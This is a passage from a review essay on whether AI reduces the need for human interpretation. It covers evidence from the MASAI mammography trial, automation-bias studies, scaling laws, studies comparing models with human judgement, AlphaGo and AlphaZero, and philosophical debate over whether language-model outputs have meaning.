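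The main risk was that one reader would miss cancers that two would have found. These might later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The researchers followed every woman for at least two years to count interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

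| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

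Radiologists using AI did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The reduction is close to the 45% in the idealised example. Only 7.2% of images went to two readers because of their score, which alone would have cut readings by slightly more than 45%. But in both groups, two radiologists also met to discuss difficult cases, about 4% of the total, and AI did not make these discussions less common.

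Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never harm the patient. None of these were of the lowest grade, which most often leads to unnecessary treatment.

The news site ecancer described the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading produced at most 20% more interval cancers than the usual method, and the result narrowly met that limit. The share of cancers found by screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase.

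MASAI is strong evidence that a machine can take over a large share of one kind of interpretation. The number of women was fixed, so the saving per image was also a saving in total. But annual growth of 8%, the rate the UK reported for CT and MRI, would cancel out a 44% cut in seven to eight years.

The trial counted readings but did not time them. Lång and colleagues estimated that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less to read the first 80,000 women's images, but they assumed a rate of 50 images an hour in both groups. A radiologist who reads alone or considers the software's marks might well take longer over each image.

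The trial also didn't follow women long enough to measure deaths from breast cancer, and couldn't establish how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. It used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The AI both reduced the number of readers and pointed out suspicious areas, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The trial compared AI support with none, not a larger model with a smaller one, so it shows what a good system can do but not what scaling adds.

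### Reading without a doctor

MASAI had no group in which software read mammograms alone. Lång and colleagues mentioned that relying on software alone was ethically and legally uncertain, and they left every decision to call a woman back to radiologists.

Data from the safety analysis give an idea of what a second threshold would have done. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 images that scored between 1 and 7. That is about one per 5,000 images, or about 100 hours of reading per cancer at the assumed speed. Among images that scored 10, they found one cancer per 14 images. If nobody had read the images that scored 1 to 7, readings would have fallen by roughly 81% instead of 44%, and screening would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers it found.

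A Swedish study of 55,581 women by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, published in 2023, came closer to testing AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram, and any of them could flag it for discussion at a meeting of radiologists. The mammograms that AI flagged led to 246 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for those that the two radiologists flagged, but the radiologists at the meeting still decided which of the flagged women to call back.

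In some narrower tasks, software may already read without a doctor. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system, then called IDx-DR, that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. A clinic without an eye specialist takes the photographs, and the software returns either a referral to a specialist or advice to test again in a year. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that in a trial of 900 people the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it.

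The specialist has nothing to interpret for patients the machine clears. However, the machine would still refer 93 of every 1,000 patients without the disease, and an eye doctor would have to examine them. If the clinic had never tested these patients before, the referrals would add to the specialist's work, although they would also save some patients' sight.

In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and passes the rest to a radiologist. Morales told Xataka that European law requires effective supervision and forbids AI to make clinical decisions on its own, but ChestLink suggests that the limit is less clear in practice. Both approved systems answer one limited question and send anything doubtful to a person.

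### Whether a human reading adds accuracy

A doctor's review of a machine's output is medically worthwhile if it improves the result. It can do so even if the doctor is no more accurate than the machine, as long as they make different mistakes.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* looked back at 2,041 cancers in screened women and set an AI system's threshold so that it found as many as the first human reader, 1,301. The reader flagged 100 more of the cancers that screening caught, while the AI flagged 100 more of those that appeared later as interval cancers. This difference is partly due to how interval cancers are defined, as ones the radiologists did not catch at screening. But because the AI and the reader flagged different cancers, a combination could still do better. In a simulated programme where AI replaced the first reader and a person remained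 as the second, the pair found 1,555 of the cancers, compared with 1,509 for two people.

In the full MASAI trial, the software classed 655 images as extra high risk, but radiologists called back only 38.9% of those women, although they had been told to call back nearly all of them. If the radiologists had followed the software every time, they would have called back about 400 women in addition to the 1,110 they did. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' judgement with keeping false alarms low.

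Experiments on individual doctors have been less encouraging. In "Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence" (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history made the assessments more accurate. The AI's predictions slowed the radiologists down and did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the predictions were more accurate than those of most of the radiologists.

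Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of a reasoner who combines the evidence correctly, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction relative to their own view. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Agreement between a radiologist and an AI means less if both responded to the same odd shadow than if each noticed something different. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

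This pattern extends beyond radiology. In "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful", Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, many outside medicine. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing an answer, such as a diagnosis. The combination beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of it when the AI outperformed people.

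A trial that compares doctors with and without AI shows whether the AI helps doctors. Researchers also have to test the AI alone to learn whether the doctor is needed for accuracy, and few medical trials do this.

Sánchez describes in detail a 2024 randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked through written descriptions of difficult cases, and half of them could use GPT-4, a large language model. Graders who didn't know which group each answer came from gave the physicians with GPT-4 a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked poor questions, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but they didn't test these explanations.

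The trial doesn't show that a hospital could get 92% without physicians. It had only six cases, and the estimate of GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it ranged from 2 to 30 percentage points. Also, someone had already examined the patients and decided which facts to write down, so much of the interpretation was done before the model received the case.

Later trials suggest that the way doctors use a model can make a large difference:

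- Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians questions about how to manage patients, where several answers may be reasonable. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent two minutes longer on each case.
- Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 diagnose cases separately, then had the model write a comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the model went first, compared with 75% with ordinary reference tools. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the combined scores.
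- Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), in a study with OpenAI, examined 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A system based on GPT-4o, a later version of the model, read the clinicians' notes in the background and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no comparison with the model alone.

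The model helped doctors in all of these studies, but doctors did not clearly improve on the model in any of them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old by late 2026 standards. A stronger model should score higher on its own, which makes it harder for a doctor to add accuracy on a written case. The doctor still has information from examining the patient that the model lacks, unless it also goes into the notes.

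### Automation bias in mammography

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave the machine too little weight, but in other settings people give it too much, a tendency called automation bias. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias directly.

Researchers asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

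These figures don't predict error rates in practice, because a clinic would soon stop using a system that was wrong in 30% of cases, and no patient depended on the radiologists' answers. But they show that having a radiologist check each output is a weaker safeguard than it appears, since wrong suggestions changed the answers of radiologists who could classify most such images correctly.

AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also covers, ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have been reassured when they saw no mark. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

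Training may not solve the problem. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through cases with a language model. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect. People may also trust advice too readily whatever its source. In a separate experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

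MASAI's designers tried to make use of this bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and to look harder when it was high. The results are consistent with this, although Lång and colleagues warned that reliance on the software could increase over time and become harmful.

Reliance on AI could also erode the skills needed to check it, as Bainbridge predicted for industrial operators. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that highlights growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

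### When review lowers accuracy

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right. A doctor reviews all 100, corrects five of the ten errors and wrongly overrules six of the 90 correct answers. The review lowers the score from 90 to 89.

More generally, let *a* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

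**c × (1 − a) > w × a**

When the machine is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors improves overall accuracy only by spoiling fewer than 5.6% of its correct answers. When the machine is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.5%. Reviewers therefore need to be more accurate as the machine improves, and one who helps today can do harm after an upgrade even if their own performance stays the same. Automation bias makes this worse by lowering *c*, the share of errors that people correct, while the overconfidence in their own judgment that Agarwal and colleagues found raises *w*, the share of correct answers they spoil.

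This argument supports the view that scaling can reduce the need for human interpretation, at least where correctness is the only purpose. But it treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't in medicine. Radiologists who read MASAI's 30,464 low-scoring images called back 259 women, six of whom had cancer. By a simple count, the readings corrected six errors and added 253. Few people would call them worthless on that basis, because a missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm usually means more tests and some anxious weeks. Some of the women called back had also reported symptoms such as a lump, and would have needed tests whatever the image looked like.

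Whether to keep those readings depends on how many false alarms and radiologist hours a programme will accept to find one more cancer. Finding six cancers took about 600 hours and produced 253 false alarms. Radiologists could instead spend those hours on women with high scores or on patients waiting for other scans.

Where doctors stop reviewing each case, somebody still has to check how the system performs overall, and case-by-case review may not show this anyway. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Researchers later compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had been interpreting those alerts every day, but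 they couldn't work out the error rate from seeing one patient at a time.

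## Whether larger models come closer to human judgement, 2016 to 2026

Hospitals can measure how often a mammography system errs because it does one task and later diagnoses show whether it was right. Most other uses of AI have no such record, so people who expect scaling to reduce the need for human interpretation across many kinds of work often rely on a broader claim, that larger models come closer to human judgement. If a model read a contract much as a careful colleague would, its users could trust its summary about as often as they trust the colleague's.

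A model can come closer to human judgement by matching people's answers more often, or by resembling people in what it notices, what it fails to expect and where it goes wrong. It can match people's answers without resembling them, as a calculator does when it gets the same sums as an accountant. When more answers match, people have fewer errors to catch. Resemblance helps them guess which outputs to check, for instance if the model fails on the same items that people find hard, which researchers call difficulty concordance.

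### The bitter lesson and the scaling law

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) made the best-known case for scaling. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess objected that people didn't play that way. Sutton described the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helped at first, but as computing got cheaper, methods that could use more of it kept improving after the others had stalled.

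Sutton's essay supports the claim that scaling improves performance, but it offers little evidence that scaling makes machines judge as people do, since the winning chess program succeeded without playing like a person. Sutton thought the contents of human minds were too complex to build into a machine, and he wanted systems that could make their own discoveries. His examples also come from tasks with a clear ground truth, such as who won the game or which words the speaker said.

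Language models are a more promising case for human-likeness because they learn from text that people wrote. A model predicts this text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

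**L = (C₀ / C)^0.05**

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. The law applies when developers divide the compute well between a larger model and more data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3 falls to 2.67, and the probability that the model typically gives to the right token (e^−L, a geometric mean) rises from 5.0% to 6.9%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

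The curve can't continue forever, because no one can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a version of the law that includes a floor on the loss. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes this floor as the loss of an ideal model, which should correspond to the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of the text.

Loss measures how well a model predicts what people write, and models already do this better than people. In "Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction" (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did worse than even a relatively small version of the language model GPT-3. Once a model has passed human performance, lowering its loss takes it further from that performance on the task developers train it to do.

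### Predictable averages and unpredictable outputs

People also can't tell from a model's loss how well it will do on a particular task. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, collected examples of this. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The paper compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day. The loss averages over so many kinds of text that one skill can change abruptly while the average barely moves.

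Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that many sudden jumps in ability among larger models come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%. A developer who scored single digits would see steady progress and might have predicted the result. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the change is still abrupt for a user deciding whether to check the answer.

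Other abilities go unnoticed because nobody has tested for them. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether they would reoffend. They opposed using language models for this and chose the task as a warning. Although its developers hadn't built it to assess defendants, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool from the US justice system. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. Both the accuracy and the racial disparity increased with model size.

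A larger general-purpose model can need less checking on familiar tasks while producing new kinds of output that nobody has learned to check. A user can't infer from good average performance that a particular summary is right.

### Surprise and reading speed

The loss is an average of surprisal, which is −log *p* for a single word or token. People read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers can test whether words with high surprisal also slow readers down.

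Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how well surprisal from 17 language models predicts human reading times. The models came from three families and ranged from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. One dataset came from 181 people who pressed a button to reveal each next word of a story, and the other recorded the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted reading times from simple features such as word length and position, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved.

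In every model family, word probabilities from the smallest model improved predictions of human reading times the most, and the fit got steadily worse as the models grew. Predictions from larger models particularly underestimated the time people spend on nouns and adjectives, including proper names. For example, someone reading about an obscure battle may pause at the general's name, while a large model trained on thousands of history pages gives that name a high probability. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, attributed the effect mainly to the volume of training data. The fit peaked at about two billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, and then declined. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) ruled out the possibility that the effect arose because larger models had already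 seen the test passages during training.

Later studies have complicated this result. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and users get only the last layer's prediction. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, extracted predictions from the earlier layers of 21 models and compared them with 15 sets of human data. When the comparison used each model's best-fitting layer, larger models generally fit the data at least as well as smaller ones. Exceptions included one task in which people choose between two possible next words, and several languages other than English. The finding suggests that a large model contains something like a smaller, more human-like predictor whose output users don't see.

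Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, proposed an explanation based on how quickly the eyes move. A reader usually spends less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs more than 100 milliseconds to plan the move to the next one. That leaves too little time to work out the full meaning of the sentence so far, so reading speed may depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how often a word follows the one or two before it. Michaelov and Levy tested ten models at many points in their training against the eye movements of 470 people. The models usually predicted reading times best when their predictions most resembled those simple statistics, and did worse as they learned more complex patterns.

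If they are right, larger models diverge more than smaller ones from a fast, shallow part of human reading, but perhaps not from what people conclude after reading the sentence. The reading-time results would then be weak evidence about judgement.

The effect also depends on the text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens. The table shows how much each model improved predictions of the total time people spent on each word. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row because the datasets differ in size.

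| What people read | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model fit best for the novel, but for the encyclopedia-style passages it lost almost three-quarters of the smaller models' advantage. One possible reason, which Zhu and colleagues didn't establish, is that factual passages contain more names and facts that a large model has learned and a reader hasn't. Even their largest model is very small by 2026 standards.

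### Judging sentences

Deciding whether a sentence is grammatical is closer to what people usually mean by judgement. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) asked three chatbots whether each of 40 sentences was grammatical, repeating each question ten times. One ungrammatical sentence was "The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism for a bad trial."

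ChatGPT-4, the largest of the three models, judged correctly whether a sentence was grammatical 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for 80 people who had judged the same sentences. But its lead came entirely from grammatical sentences, where it was right 93.5% of the time. That implies it was right about 67% of the time on ungrammatical ones, which is worse than the people did. It was also slightly more likely than the people were to change its answer when the researchers repeated a question (12.5% compared with 9.6%).

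The other two chatbots, Bard and ChatGPT-3.5, were less accurate than ChatGPT-4. They were about equal to each other, although ChatGPT-3.5 is somewhat larger. All three also differ in data and training, and OpenAI has never published the size of ChatGPT-4, which Dentella and colleagues put at 1.5 trillion parameters. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

The method is also in dispute. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) criticised an earlier study for asking the models an open-ended question while people pressed one of two keys. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the exact prompt people had seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed the people. They also paired each sentence with a near-copy differing only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities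 that two older models assigned to each. The models nearly always favoured the grammatical version, except in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, which people also misjudge.

Dentella and colleagues replied that a probability isn't a judgement about grammar, because a person has to decide that a low number means "ungrammatical". They also thought it inconsistent to call models human-like while rejecting a test that works for humans. Their objection matters in everyday use because someone who asks a chatbot whether a sentence is correct sees its answer and not its probabilities. But the best models of 2023 scored at roughly human accuracy or above on both methods, and current models are much stronger.

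People also differ in their judgements. In the earlier study, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers had classed as ungrammatical. A model that matched the researchers' classifications perfectly would therefore disagree with many participants.

### Shapes, similarities and visual strategies

In vision, whether larger models are more human-like depends heavily on the test. The most favourable result comes from pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people name either the shape or the texture, they name the shape 96% of the time. Most earlier neural networks did so only 20–30% of the time. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported in "Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" (2023) that their largest model reached 87%. They trained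 it on about 4 billion images, so the data may have contributed as much as the number of parameters.

In "Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations" (2023), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues took sets of three pictures from which people had chosen the odd one out, and checked whether each network's internal representation singled out the same picture. Guessing would match a third of the choices, and because people disagree with one another, even a perfect model of the average person could match only about 67%. A network's size and design made almost no difference to how well it matched people, while its training data and the task it had learned mattered much more.

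For "Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans" (2022), Thomas Fel and colleagues compared the areas of a picture that people relied on to recognise an object with the areas that most affected the answers of 84 networks. The more accurate networks tended to match people less closely. Fel and colleagues then trained networks to use the same areas as people, and these networks became both more human-like and more accurate.

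These results are compatible, because a network can identify a cat by its shape while relying on a patch of ear that a person would ignore. It can also name every object correctly and still group them in ways that seem odd to people. Someone who sees only the network's labels can't detect either of these differences from human judgement.

There is a theoretical argument that the differences should shrink. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that more capable vision and language models increasingly agree with each other about which things are similar, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared representation of the world that produced their data. If human minds represent that same world, models might converge on human representations too. Muttenthaler's results are a reason to doubt this, since models could agree with each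 other without agreeing with people.

### What human data adds

If scale alone doesn't make models human-like, developers can train them on human judgements. In "Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels" (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's similarity judgements, used it to label a much larger set of images, and trained other vision models on those labels. The resulting models matched people's judgements better, on both fine distinctions and broad categories, and did better on several standard machine learning tasks.

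For "A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition" (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did. But predicting people's choices is different from making good ones, and a model that made common human mistakes when reviewing contracts would need as much checking as a person.

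Together, the tests suggest that larger models come closer to people mainly on answers that people largely agree on, such as what a picture shows or which of two sentences is correct. Training rewards those answers directly or indirectly. Models are less likely to become more like people in ways that training doesn't reward, such as which parts of a picture they rely on. They may even become less like people in responses that come from human limits, such as a reader's surprise at an unfamiliar name. These conclusions generalise from a small number of tests, most of them on models that are several years old.

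The fact that larger models' answers are closer to human ones matters most when people only need to know whether an output is right. The remaining differences matter when people try to predict where a model will fail, because their experience with human colleagues may mislead them.

### Move 37

In some fields the best systems now exceed human judgement. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself.

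On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players traditionally used the third line to secure territory along the edge and the fourth to gain influence over the centre. A fifth-line move seemed to give the opponent too much territory underneath. A commentator thought it was a mistake, and Lee took about 15 minutes to respond. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo calculated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play the move.

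AlphaGo won the game. The stone later helped it in the centre and worked with stones from a fight elsewhere on the board, and professionals came to regard the move as brilliant. Fan Hui, the European champion, who was working with DeepMind, first thought that no human would play it and then called it beautiful. Players who studied the match began to experiment with moves they had learned to avoid.

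Three days after move 37, in the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move of his own and AlphaGo responded badly. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo made the mistake on move 79 but that its evaluation only reflected it around move 87. AlphaGo then played several poor moves, and Lee won his only game of the match. An output that looks strange to an expert can therefore be an insight or an error, and the expert may need a long time to tell which.

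In "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported direct evidence that a stronger Go program could play less like a human. They compared a network trained on human games with AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train.

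Human Go players then learned from AI. In "Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty" (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program newer than AlphaGo to rate more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo's success. Players also made more moves that no one had tried in the same position before, and these new moves were more often good. The timing is consistent with AI's influence, but the study can't fully separate that influence from other changes in the game.

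Someone who only wanted AlphaGo to win didn't have to study or understand move 37, because the final score showed whether the program was playing well. Other advice, such as a strange recommendation about a company's suppliers, is harder to check because there is no similar score to judge it by.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Go players had to work out the machine's ideas from its games. In "Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero" (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind and several universities tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had taught itself chess without human games.

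The researchers looked for "concepts", meaning patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from weaker alternatives. For each candidate, they collected chess positions that showed the pattern strongly and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them. They kept the concept only if this version got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that were as typical of human games as of AlphaZero's, since these were probably already familiar.

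Four of the world's top grandmasters then looked for the best moves in a set of positions, saw AlphaZero's choices for those positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the final round than in the first. Nobody had described the concepts to them in words, so they had to find the common idea in the examples themselves.

The result is only a first demonstration, because the study had four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The researchers had also selected concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the test doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's remaining knowledge people could learn. Even this small gain required a purpose-built search through the network and the time of some of the world's best players, and it came six years after AlphaZero first learned the game.

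## Meaning, values and legal responsibility, 2018 to 2026

AlphaZero's outputs were chess moves, each with a single meaning. The rules determine who wins, and nobody is legally responsible for a lost game. Little of what language models write has these properties. Some scholars argue that people would have to interpret such text even if it contained no errors, because someone would still have to give it a meaning, choose between defensible readings, decide what matters or take legal responsibility for the result.

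### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They call the text itself "form" and define meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that people can use it to convey. Understanding *e* means recovering *i*. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, so a system trained only on text never observes the intents.

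They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. A may accept this as a meaningful reply, but only because she supplies all the meaning herself, as ELIZA's users did. The octopus fails when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a real stick.

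Bender and Koller's argument directly challenges scaling because they thought no amount of additional text would help. They expected any system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but they don't learn only from form, so this doesn't refute the argument. Developers also train them on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning from such data. They made a similar concession about programming languages. A model that sees only Java code can't learn what the code does, they argued, but some code online comes with tests that give the correct output for a particular input. The argument therefore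 applies to few of the systems people now use and gives little reason to expect those systems to fail at practical tasks.

### Where words get their meaning

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, rejected the argument's starting point that a word gets its meaning mainly from reference, its link to things in the world. The word "justice", for example, has no object to point to. People would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, without ever having seen one, because they know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts, and text contains a great deal of evidence about those relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite a model that learned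 only from text and recovered much of how colours relate to one another.

They also reported that these internal relations had come to match human data better as language models improved, although in Muttenthaler's similarity tests, size had almost no such effect in vision networks. They didn't claim that models grasp everything people do. Models lacked, for example, knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's choice of words.

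Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accepted that meaning requires reference but argued that reference is surprisingly easy to achieve. Suppose Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke's word refers to Peano because a history of use connects it to him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone, because no such history would connect their marks to Peano.

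A model's training text also has this kind of history. Whether the model's own words inherit it depends on whether the model counts as part of a community of speakers, which Mandelkern and Linzen left open.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, answered both replies. One of their examples is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. A human speaker's intention settles which reading is correct, but they argue that a model has no such intentions, so nothing settles it. They extend the point to all language, because any string of letters could mean something different under different conventions.

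Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the appeal to conceptual roles because the same pattern of relations can fit quite different things. For example, the table that defines "and" in logic also describes an electrical circuit. They also argue, against Mandelkern and Linzen, that a speaker needs at least an implicit intention to use a word as other people do, and that models can't have one. Readers therefore supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. They think this usually works well. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, the reader assumes it means the animal, because a flying cricket bat would make the answer false and useless.

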